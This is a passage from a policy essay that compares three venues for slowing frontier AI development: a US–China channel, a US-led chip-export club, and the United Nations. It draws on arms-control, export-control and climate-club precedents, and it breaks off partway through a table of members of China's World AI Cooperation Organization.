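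Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, and that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for stable relations. It does not mention a military agreement. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a wider understanding on AI safety, but neither Bessent's interview nor the Xinhua report specifies what the guardrails would be.

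Even on Bessent's account, the new understanding goes only modestly beyond earlier diplomacy. Joe Biden and Xi had affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the new understanding extends that principle to other military operations. It does not slow anyone's research. It is unclear whether the promised November round of the dialogue took place. It was still due on 17 November, and neither Bessent's interview nor Xinhua's report of the leaders' meeting mentions a session. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

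At the meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi asked for safety coordination between their two countries, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump has still kept talking to Xi about AI, so a bilateral deal is the only kind of international limit that he has not already ruled out in principle.

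### Why observers expected something smaller than a slowdown

Few people who followed the summits thought they would produce limits on development. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News for *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but both have praised AI as a means of competing. This makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together", she said. American statements support her view. When Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. After Shenzhen, Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

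Chinese state media and commentators were suspicious of Washington too. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that they thought Washington had asked for the talks because it feared losing its lead, and that they expected it to tighten controls on Chinese AI. The chip restrictions of November will not have eased their suspicion.

Longer-term views were less gloomy. After the May meeting, researchers at Fudan University (2026) called the prospects for cooperation promising. The full title of the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) adds that readers should not count the two leaders out either. The analysts who spoke to ABC News named AI-assisted terrorism as a danger to both countries and thought modest steps were possible. Such steps include sharing test methods, warning of accidents and keeping humans in charge of weapons.

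Such deals are easier because neither side gives up much by keeping them. A government that warns its rival about a runaway model does not fall behind in the race, and it benefits if the rival does the same. A slowdown requires each side to give up something valuable and trust the other to do so too.

The small deals could still prepare for a larger one. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other of long-range ballistic missile launches at least a day in advance, through newly opened notification centres. An AI incident channel could carry similar notices about large training runs, giving each side practice at checking the other's reports. But the Cold War sequence was slow. The Moscow–Washington hotline was set up in 1963, and the first agreement limiting the two countries' long-range missiles came in 1972. Nine years is far too long for AI, where a waiting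 period of 60 to 90 days is considered a serious proposal.

### The American and Soviet record

Arms control offers the best evidence that two hostile powers can restrain each other without outside help. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, both countries gave up all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American. The Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many because the treaty set the same limit for both countries, zero. An equal cap on compute would likewise require the United States to give up more than China.

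American and Soviet inspectors counted each other's missiles, watched their destruction and could visit former bases at short notice. The closest parallel to AI was at a missile factory in the Soviet town of Votkinsk. The factory had made the banned SS-20 and still made the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed, and the first stages of the two looked much alike. So for thirteen years American inspectors lived beside the factory, measured large loads as they left and could X-ray a canister to see which missile was inside. Soviet inspectors had a similar post outside a plant in Utah. Data centres pose the same problem, because the same chips can do permitted and forbidden work. They are harder to inspect, however, because nobody can tell what a chip is computing by looking at it.

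The treaty also took six years to reach. Talks opened in November 1981, and the Soviet side walked out two years later when American missiles began to arrive in Western Europe. After the talks resumed in 1985, Gorbachev insisted on a single package that included limits on Reagan's missile-defence programme. He dropped that condition in February 1987, and the two leaders signed ten months later. This history is relevant to proposals to tie an AI agreement to tariffs, because the package kept the talks broad and important, but the two sides reached a deal only after Gorbachev agreed to separate the issues.

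INF inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, and both sides then relied on satellites and other intelligence. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of having tested a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own, and no neutral body could settle the matter. The United States left the treaty in August 2019, both because of the alleged violation and because the treaty had never bound China. Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told Congress in 2017 that about 95 per cent of China's missile force would have broken the treaty if China had been a member.

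New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010, capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each, without banning any weapons outright, and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Negotiators finished it in about a year, largely because they could reuse the methods and habits of an earlier treaty. It survived two changes of US president, and Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin extended it for five years in 2021. But the inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia refused to readmit inspectors in 2022, when Western sanctions over Ukraine were in force, and suspended its participation the following year. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor.

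In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Putin repeated the Reagan–Gorbachev statement that nobody can win a nuclear war. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, report that the three leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but gave no date and made no commitment on weapons. China has long avoided formal nuclear talks by arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than the other two countries' arsenals, and it could make the same argument about its stock of advanced chips.

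On balance, the record supports starting with a two-party channel. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other deeply, but they accepted foreign inspectors at their missile factories and destroyed thousands of missiles. However, the New START inspections depended on good relations over other matters, and the INF Treaty became less useful to the United States once China, which was not a party, was building the same kinds of missiles.

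### Objections to a channel for two

The US–China channel has no staff of its own, whereas the United Nations has thousands of officials, and a new AI inspectorate would need technical people who stay in their jobs for years. But the arms-control treaties between Washington and Moscow operated without an international secretariat. Each side set up its own inspection agency, joint commissions met to discuss complaints, and notification centres in the two capitals exchanged messages in fixed formats around the clock. Washington and Beijing could copy all of this within months if they wanted to. They would still lack a neutral judge, as those treaties did, and the dispute over Russia's cruise missile went on for five years before the INF Treaty ended.

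Dependence on two leaders is a bigger weakness at present. "As long as you and I are in charge", Trump told Xi in Shenzhen, "we are never going to have a problem." Trump's term ends in January 2029, his party lost ground in the November 2026 elections, and the Communist Party will decide in 2027 whether Xi remains its leader. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, sees an effort to move beyond this dependence. He told the Associated Press, in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), that working groups and crisis channels could make stability "more durable and institutionalized". An American president can make a political deal alone, and the next president can drop it the same way. A treaty needs the approval of two thirds of the Senate, which makes it slower to get and harder to abandon, although a president can still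 leave one, as happened with the INF treaty.

Allies would have good reason to resent a deal made without them. If Washington and Beijing agreed to cap chip purchases, ASML, TSMC and the South Korean firms that supply much of the memory for AI chips would lose sales without having had a say. Allied governments were already uneasy about Trump's growing closeness to Putin at Shenzhen. The INF treaty suggests a partial solution. The United States had stationed missiles in Belgium, Britain, Italy and West Germany and planned to station more in the Netherlands, so it signed a separate agreement with all five countries that allowed Soviet inspections on their territory. West Germany also promised to scrap its own Pershing missiles, which the treaty did not cover. The United States and China could likewise negotiate an AI deal between themselves, with side agreements for the countries that hold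 chip factories or host American and Chinese data centres.

Excluding the rest of the world is harder to defend. People in every country would bear the consequences if the two governments chose too weak a limit, and would lose some of the benefits of AI if the limit were too strict. China supports a larger role for UN bodies and has proposed an AI organisation of its own, so it may not want to appear to settle the question with Washington alone. Defenders of a two-party deal can reply that an early agreement between the countries that build the models would protect everyone better than a fair process that finishes too late, and that others could join afterwards. That reply is strongest while no third country can train a frontier model. Once one can, Washington and Beijing would each have a reason to leave the agreement, just as China's missiles, which the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces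 Treaty did not limit, gave the United States a reason to leave that treaty in 2019.

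## The case for a club led by the United States

A club led by the United States could start without China's consent, which a deal between the two countries would require. The United States and a handful of its partners control nearly every step in making advanced AI chips. They could agree on limits among themselves and then sell chips only to countries that accept the same limits. A country that refused would have to develop AI on fewer and worse chips, so supporters of a club expect most countries to join.

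The club's main advantage is its built-in penalty, the loss of access to chips, which would hurt much more than losing the tariff cuts that Washington and Beijing are discussing. Members could impose this penalty through their own export licences, without a UN Security Council vote that China could veto.

### Who controls the supply of chips

To make an AI chip, engineers first lay out billions of transistors with specialised software. A factory prints the layout onto silicon wafers with lithography machines, which project patterns of light, and uses other machines to deposit, etch and inspect thin layers of material. The finished chip goes into a package with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep it busy. The shares below are rounded, and most date from 2024 or 2025.

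| Step | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia sells roughly four fifths of AI chips; its main rivals, including AMD, Broadcom and Google, are also American |
| Design software | Synopsys and Cadence (United States) and Siemens EDA (German-owned) have about three quarters of the market |
| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands) makes every extreme-ultraviolet machine, the kind used for the most advanced chips |
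| Other machines | Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA (United States) and Tokyo Electron (Japan) sell most of them |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips; Samsung (South Korea) and Intel (United States) make most of the rest |
| Memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea) and Micron (United States) make nearly all high-bandwidth memory |

The United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could together stop most of the world's supply of advanced AI chips. Any one of them could also seriously weaken the controls by refusing to cooperate.

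China can make some AI chips without help from the United States and its allies. SMIC, its largest chipmaker, uses older lithography machines and exposes the finest layers of each chip several times, which is slower and ruins more chips. In 2025, Nvidia was selling millions of AI chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that June that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 that year.

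### Export controls and the G7

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China advanced AI chips and the tools to make them. It relied partly on the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims authority over goods that foreign factories make with American technology. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American machines or software, so the rule covers TSMC in Taiwan. The Netherlands and Japan introduced their own licensing rules for chip-making machines in 2023. The Dutch government had never let ASML ship an extreme-ultraviolet machine to China.

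The Biden administration came close to designing a worldwide club in January 2025. Its AI Diffusion Rule would have let eighteen allies and partners buy American AI chips almost freely, barred sales to China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes, and capped sales to most other countries. Companies could have exceeded the caps by meeting security standards. Those standards concerned theft and resale, but a government could have made a limit on training runs a condition of the same licences. The Trump administration scrapped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

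Washington has also loosened its controls on China when it suited the president. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than earlier rules allowed, in return for a quarter of the revenue. The Commerce Department tightened the rules again in November 2026. A government considering limits in return for chips would have to weigh whether Washington might soon sell them to everybody anyway.

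The G7 (the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Japan) could provide a club's political leadership. In 2023 it produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers through its Hiroshima Process. Alden and Chan (2025), in *Towards a Johannesburg declaration on AI governance*, consider this kind of work more concrete than the broad efforts at the United Nations.

The G7 has also tried to use control of a scarce service against a rival. In December 2022 it joined the European Union and Australia in capping the price of Russian crude oil at $60 a barrel. Insurers in those countries covered about 90 per cent of the world's ocean-going shipping and could insure a Russian cargo only if it sold at or below the cap. Russia assembled a "shadow fleet" of old tankers with other insurance and sold much of its oil above the cap. Lithography machines are far harder to replace than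 insurance, so a chip club would probably hold for longer, but a determined outsider would look for substitutes as Russia did.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, an initiative that the US State Department launched in December 2025, includes more of the chip-making countries than the G7 does. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), by the Washington think tank ITIF, lists seven founding signatories: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 there were 25 signatories. The European Commission signed for the EU in June (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026), but the Dutch government, not the Commission, decides on export licences for ASML's machines.

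Signatories of the *Pax Silica Declaration* promise to cooperate on investment security, reliable supply chains and the enforcement of their own rules on sensitive technology. They will also "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. This access is an early form of club benefit, but signatories do not have to restrain AI development in return. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Jeffrey Bean of ORF America, a think tank in Washington, notes that critics have called the initiative non-binding and unfocused, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. He still rates it highly among the arrangements available.

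A smaller group of ten governments went further on 15 November 2026 by signing the San Francisco Declaration. The signatories were the seven founders, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. They proposed five working groups, including one on technology security, and agreed on common definitions of the technologies they want to protect, which members need in order to withhold a technology together. But Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) describes the declaration as political cooperation that creates no automatic trade bans or treaty obligations. Neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan signed it, so the home governments of ASML and TSMC are outside the group that would discuss technology security.

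Funding is also uncertain. In March, the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund. In August, it invited bids for a system, starting in Panama, that would use cryptography to verify shipments and could eventually help customs officers track chips in transit. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of the fund the government had spent, or whether anyone had won the Panama contract, which is worth up to $50 million.

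### Why a club needs a penalty

The economist William Nordhaus worked out the logic of such clubs for climate change. A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost of the cuts, while the rest of the world gets most of the benefit. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) starts with a simple model in which countries act alone. Each sets a carbon price equal to the worldwide damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide multiplied by its own share of world output. If there are ten equal countries, each sets a price a tenth as high as it should be.

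Voluntary coalitions do only slightly better than countries acting alone. As more countries join, the agreed carbon price rises further above what each would choose alone, so each is more tempted to leave and benefit from the others' efforts without contributing. When the countries in Nordhaus's model are identical, only coalitions of two or three are stable. AI development has the same problem if the main danger is an accident that would harm everyone, because a country that slows down bears the burden of safety that its rivals also enjoy.

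Nordhaus's solution is to make staying out expensive. Members of his club adopt a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on everything they import from non-members. He gives four conditions for a successful club:

- there is a shared benefit
- membership is worth its dues for every member
- members can exclude or penalise outsiders cheaply
- nobody wants to leave

Nordhaus tested the idea on a model of the world economy with fifteen regions, using four carbon prices and eleven tariff rates from zero to 10 per cent. In one example, the price is $25 a tonne, the other rich countries have joined, and the United States is deciding whether to follow. With no tariff, joining would cost it $8.2 billion a year. With a 4 per cent tariff, joining would leave it $44.1 billion a year better off than staying out, because it would escape the other members' tariffs and gain from its own tariffs on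 countries still outside.

No region joined without a tariff at any of the four carbon prices. At $25, a 3 per cent tariff captured all the potential gains from cooperation, and at $50 a 5 per cent tariff captured nearly all of them. At $100, some regions stayed out even with a 10 per cent tariff. With medium tariffs, the $100 club produced a lower average carbon price than the $50 club because most countries preferred paying the tariff to joining. By the same logic, an AI club that demanded a complete halt might slow development less than one that asked for a 90-day wait.

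Most of the differences between a chip embargo and Nordhaus's tariff weaken the analogy. In his model, a small tariff earns money for the countries that impose it, whereas an embargo costs them sales. China accounted for more than a third of ASML's revenue in 2024. Nordhaus also assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, and China can. It refines about nine tenths of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers need for the magnets in motors and many other products, and it restricted exports of them in 2025 during its trade dispute with the United States. Finally, an embargo can stop working if the target learns to make its own chips, while a tariff does not weaken in this way.

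### When a state would join

A state joins the club when restraint costs it less than the access it gains plus the penalty it avoids. If it can get some compute elsewhere, only the remainder counts as a gain. So the condition is

C < (1 − s)V + P

where C is the cost of restraint, V is the value of full access to the club's compute, s is the share of that value available from outside, and P is any other penalty for staying out, such as a tariff.

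As an invented example, suppose V is 100 and P is 10 for three countries that differ only in how much they would lose through restraint. The right-hand side of the condition is 110 if the club is the only source of compute, 60 if outsiders can supply half the value, and 30 if they can supply four fifths.

| Country | Cost of restraint | s = 0 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No frontier developer | 10 | joins | joins | joins |
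| Building its first frontier models | 40 | joins | joins | stays out |
| Rival with established frontier developers | 90 | joins | stays out | stays out |

As outside supply grows, the club therefore loses its most important potential members first. The rival stays out once outsiders can supply a fifth of the value, while the country with no frontier developer has a reason to join until they can supply all of it. A club could have 150 members and still lack the country whose restraint the others most wanted.

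The club can respond by raising P. To attract the rival when s is one half, it would need a penalty above 40, four times the penalty in the example. It could instead lower C, perhaps by sharing the income from advanced models or letting every member use them. C also falls if a government comes to believe that uncontrolled AI would endanger its own country, so the club needs a smaller penalty.

### Three older clubs of suppliers

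The United States and its allies ran an embargo on the Soviet bloc for more than four decades through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM). It began work in Paris in 1950, without a treaty, and eventually had seventeen members: the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. They agreed on lists of banned exports, and any member could veto another's request for an exception. From 1951 American law also threatened to cut off aid to countries that shipped strategic goods to the Soviet bloc. Like Nordhaus's tariff, this penalized countries that did not cooperate.

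COCOM had no inspectors, and members sometimes cheated. In the early 1980s the Japanese firm Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers, with control systems from the Norwegian firm Kongsberg. A whistleblower exposed the sale, and in 1988 Congress barred Toshiba Machine's products from the United States for three years. Even so, COCOM is good evidence that allies can sustain an embargo against a rival, though its members did not have to slow their own technological development.

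COCOM closed in 1994, and a looser body, the Wassenaar Arrangement, replaced it in 1996. Its 42 members, which include Russia but not China, keep common lists of arms and of goods with both civilian and military uses, but each government decides for itself which exports to allow. Every change to the lists requires consensus, which became much harder to reach after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. By 2024 the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and several other members were adopting similar controls on chip-making and quantum technology outside the arrangement. An AI club would have to revise its thresholds several times a year, so it could not require consensus for each change.

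The Nuclear Suppliers Group is the closest model for an AI club. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The next year seven supplier states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London to agree on conditions for nuclear exports. Since 1992 members have promised to sell reactors and fuel only to countries that accept international inspection of all their nuclear facilities. An AI club would similarly supply AI technology to countries in return for restraint and inspection.

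The Nuclear Suppliers Group now has 48 members, including China, which joined in 2004. Its record is mixed. In 2008 the United States won an exemption for India, which had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and China has gone on building reactors in Pakistan. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, sold equipment for enriching uranium to Iran, Libya and North Korea through a private network. Still, most countries that wanted nuclear power accepted inspections to get it. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on export controls despite their rivalry because neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons.

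### Whether a club would slow its own members

The most serious objection to a club led by the United States is that it would be a way to win the AI race. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) describes Pax Silica as an effort to build a coalition to compete with China. Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs it, summed up its policy as "AI opportunity, not AI trepidation", as New India Abroad reported, and promised to resist burdensome regulation from abroad. The 35 countries that signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* in June 2026 support "pro-growth" regulation and wider access to compute. A country that joined this coalition would expect more chips, and nobody would ask it to slow its AI development.

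Supporters can reply that a licence works the same way whatever condition a government writes into it, and that a future American administration could save years by repurposing the offices, definitions and habits that Pax Silica is creating. This is reasonable, but it depends on the United States first limiting its own companies. The accord that Trump signed with six of them in September is voluntary, so for now the United States has no binding limit of its own to ask others to adopt. The Netherlands and Taiwan could in theory press Washington by restricting machines and chips for American firms, but Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence, and so does the alliance the Netherlands belongs to.

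### China outside the club

Alden and Chan list the familiar criticisms that G7-style governance includes too few countries, encourages rival blocs, and may prompt outsiders to found parallel organisations. They suggest that China's proposal for a global AI cooperation organisation can be seen as a counterpart to the G7. Chinese official media have criticised Pax Silica on similar grounds. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) called the signatories an "exclusive small circle" and predicted that excluding China would raise costs and slow innovation.

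The usual reply is that the club can admit China later, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group did. This works only if the club is willing to sell China chips once China accepts the limits. Amodei, whose plan resembles a club in its early stages, would sell China neither chips nor the machines to make them. If China expects the same treatment whether or not it restrains itself, the embargo gives it no reason to slow down. A permanent embargo might still preserve an American lead, but a club that wants Chinese restraint must offer access as a reward. That will be hard to defend in Washington, where many politicians support the controls because they hold China back.

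China is also becoming a supplier with its own export controls. On 16 October 2026 it proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. Access through websites and apps would remain unrestricted. The commerce ministry said one of its aims was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

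Beijing could use these powers to build its own bloc or to retaliate against the American controls. It could also use them in a joint suppliers' group, in which both countries agreed not to sell advanced chips or models to states that refused the limits. The Soviet Union joined the United States in a similar group for nuclear exports, which first met in London in 1975.

### Supply outside the club

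The share s in the joining condition is already above zero, partly because of smuggling. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That many H100s would fill fourteen 10,000-chip clusters, each able to reach the European training threshold in 29 days. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing that he now believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips, PBS News reported. Members could make smuggling harder by registering each chip and checking where it is.

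Domestic production in China is a slower but more lasting threat. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine, but that it had not yet made working chips. The government was aiming for 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. If they are right, the club's most valuable monopoly is secure for a few years.

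Developers of open-weight models publish the numbers that make up each model, so anyone with suitable computers can download and run it, and export licensing cannot recall the copies. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how far these models trail closed ones by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched each open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

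Kimi's gap was only 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it has widened because no better open model has appeared since. Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average gap of four months since January 2026. Both comparisons leave out unreleased models, so the leading laboratories may be further ahead.

A lead of this size would not allow much of a slowdown. Amodei would limit any American slowdown to the length of the lead over China, and a 90-day wait would use up nearly all of Kimi's 93 days if Moonshot kept its pace. But Chinese developers learn from the published work and the outputs of the leading American models, so they would probably slow down somewhat if the leaders did. The United States also has about five times as much large-cluster capacity as China in Epoch AI's 2025 dataset, and automating AI research requires running very many copies of a model at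 once. The American lead in automated research is therefore probably longer than the lead in test scores, perhaps long enough for several waiting periods, but it seems unlikely to cover the many years that Lifland thinks a slowdown must last.

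## The case for the United Nations

A slowdown that has to last for years would need China's consent, and eventually that of every country where a developer could build a large data centre. The United Nations (UN) has 193 member states, nearly every country, and its Security Council can give all of them orders whether or not they agree. No other candidate venue has either advantage.

Wide membership matters because developers could move to a country outside a narrower agreement. The parties would then have to negotiate with each such country separately, whereas a rule for all UN members would already cover those countries.

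The UN would also give a voice to countries that bear the risks of frontier AI without building it. In Stokel-Walker's *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (2026), Nighat Dad, who has served on a UN expert panel on AI, says that the power to slow AI development rests with a few companies and their host governments. Dad thinks the UN can keep other countries from being merely "the track that the AI race is run on".

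In the UN General Assembly, each state has one vote. A two-thirds majority takes at most 129 votes, and the Group of 77, a caucus of developing countries, has more than 130 members. These governments could ask for benefits such as cheap access to medical AI in return for accepting slower development. A government that had helped write the limits would probably also be more willing to turn away a company trying to get around them.

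### What each UN route can do

A General Assembly resolution is the easiest route. The Assembly controls the UN's budget and can create new bodies inside the organisation, but it can only recommend how governments should behave. A resolution against training runs above some threshold would not oblige anyone to stop one. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, proposed by the United States, in March 2024, and another, proposed by China and about helping developing countries, that July. Neither resolution limited AI development.

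The Assembly can also call a conference to negotiate a treaty, which binds only the states that ratify it. In 2017 it called a conference on protecting marine life in the high seas. Negotiators finished the text in 2023, and the treaty passed the required 60 ratifications in September 2025, as AZERTAC's *UN 'high seas' treaty clears ratification threshold* reported. It took effect in January 2026, more than eight years after the Assembly's decision. Negotiators wrote the treaty banning nuclear weapons much faster, in little more than three months of 2017, and 122 states voted for it. But no nuclear-armed state took part or has joined. An AI treaty without the United States and China would leave almost all frontier training unaffected, even if 122 states supported it.

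The third route is a Security Council decision under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. The Council must first find a threat to international peace, and it has wide discretion in doing so. In 2014, it found that the Ebola epidemic in West Africa was such a threat. Once it has found a threat, it can order measures that every UN member must carry out. A decision needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members. An abstention does not count as a veto, so the United States or China could let a decision through without endorsing it.

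Most Chapter VII decisions concern a particular country or conflict, but the Council has occasionally written general rules. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it ordered all states to make financing terrorism a crime. In 2004 it ordered them to pass laws keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from "non-State actors", by which it mainly meant terrorists and smugglers. AI companies are also non-state actors, and the Council could similarly order every government to license large training runs on its territory and refuse licences for runs above a limit, without any parliament having to ratify the rule. Such an order would not easily cover models that governments train themselves. The 2004 order also carried no penalties for states that failed to comply, and many were slow to pass the laws it required.

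The last route is a new agency. The Assembly can set one up by resolution, but an agency with rights over its members needs a founding treaty. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed what became the International Atomic Energy Agency, which came into being more than three years later.

### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

Governments have so far taken only the easiest route. In August 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies for AI, following the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 text in which member states promised closer cooperation on digital technology. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty experts, who serve in a personal capacity. Each year they summarise research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and may inform policy but not prescribe it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments, companies and other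 groups. Its subjects include safe development, the needs of developing countries and how different national rules fit together, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*.

Both mandates exclude military uses. The panel cannot inspect a data centre or demand a company's records, and the Dialogue ends with a summary by its two co-chairs that no government has to endorse. Despite these limits, the United States and Paraguay voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026, when the Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2.

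The first Dialogue met in Geneva for two days in July 2026. Stokel-Walker reports that 163 countries sent delegations and more than 3,000 people took part. The scientific panel had its first report ready, so governments could argue from the same evidence. The co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) identifies the protection of children as a recurring theme of the summary. This goal is worthwhile, and it is easy to agree on because it doesn't require any government to give up its place in the AI race.

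The next Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, when new co-chairs are supposed to look for common understandings on the most urgent subjects. Tony Oweke, who helped secure the panel and the Dialogue as an adviser to Kenya's UN mission, told Stokel-Walker that governments can review their mandates only in 2027 or 2028. Until then, the two bodies are unlikely to start work on norms, let alone limits. Any member state can still propose an Assembly resolution at any time. Oweke also complained that AI companies, which have called on governments to act together, "failed to show up in any meaningful ways" at the UN's own discussions.

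### The Security Council's session of September 2026

The Security Council has held a formal meeting on AI every year since 2023. Britain called the first and the United States the second, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast*. At the third, in September 2025, members disagreed about whether AI should be governed centrally or nationally, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*.

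France called the fourth for 23 September 2026, while world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly. Four outsiders briefed the Council: Bengio, who co-chairs the scientific panel, Altman, Amodei, and Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) sets out their proposals. Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. Altman asked for common ways to measure what models can do and how dangerous they are. He said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe.

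Amodei first proposed a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, which was narrow enough for every country to accept. He also proposed systems for verifying commitments and common tests for misuse and loss of control. Delangue, whose company had suffered a cyberattack in July involving an autonomous agent, thought the biggest risk was powerful AI in the hands of a few companies or countries. He suggested requiring companies to share complete records of what their agents do.

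None of this would directly limit the pace of development, although Altman's condition could stop a project if somebody other than the company judged the evidence. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, came closest to asking for a slowdown. The Xinhua report *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) summarises his view that AI's capabilities should develop no faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. He urged states to write common rules within the UN. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, accepted the companies' warnings and promised to pursue global standards through the G20.

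Russia's deputy ambassador said that each state should decide on its own controls and that international talks must proceed by consensus. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or constrain it with a "new global governance structure". *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) mentions no resolution or other decision. It quotes Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a think tank, as saying that the UN is not driving the global discussion of AI but "hasn't been kicked out of the car yet".

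Of the five states with a veto, France and Britain wanted common rules, while the United States and Russia opposed putting controls under international authority. China was the strongest supporter of the UN itself.

### China's view and the World AI Cooperation Organization

China presents the question mainly as one of fairness. According to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), Chinese ambassador Fu Cong told the Council that AI is the common wealth of humanity and must not become a game for rich countries and rich people. He said every state has the right to choose its own AI technology. He argued that exclusive "small circles" that force countries to take sides slow science, harm smaller states and split technical standards. China wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, with a stronger voice for developing countries. It also wants humans to keep the final decision over military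 uses.

Fu also asked for development and security to get equal weight, and Xinhua's account of his speech includes no proposal to limit how fast anyone builds stronger models. China's support for the UN as a venue is therefore weak evidence that it would accept a slowdown there. A government that expects to stay behind in AI could reasonably prefer a body where it has many supporters and the leading country has one vote, however dangerous it thinks AI is.

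China has meanwhile founded an organisation of its own. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Guterres attended the ceremony, as did representatives of other international organisations, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) reports. Eight more countries signed soon afterwards. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, written for a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists all 37 members:

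| Region | Members | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Asia (including Russia) | 16 | China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Malaysia, Vietnam, Iran |
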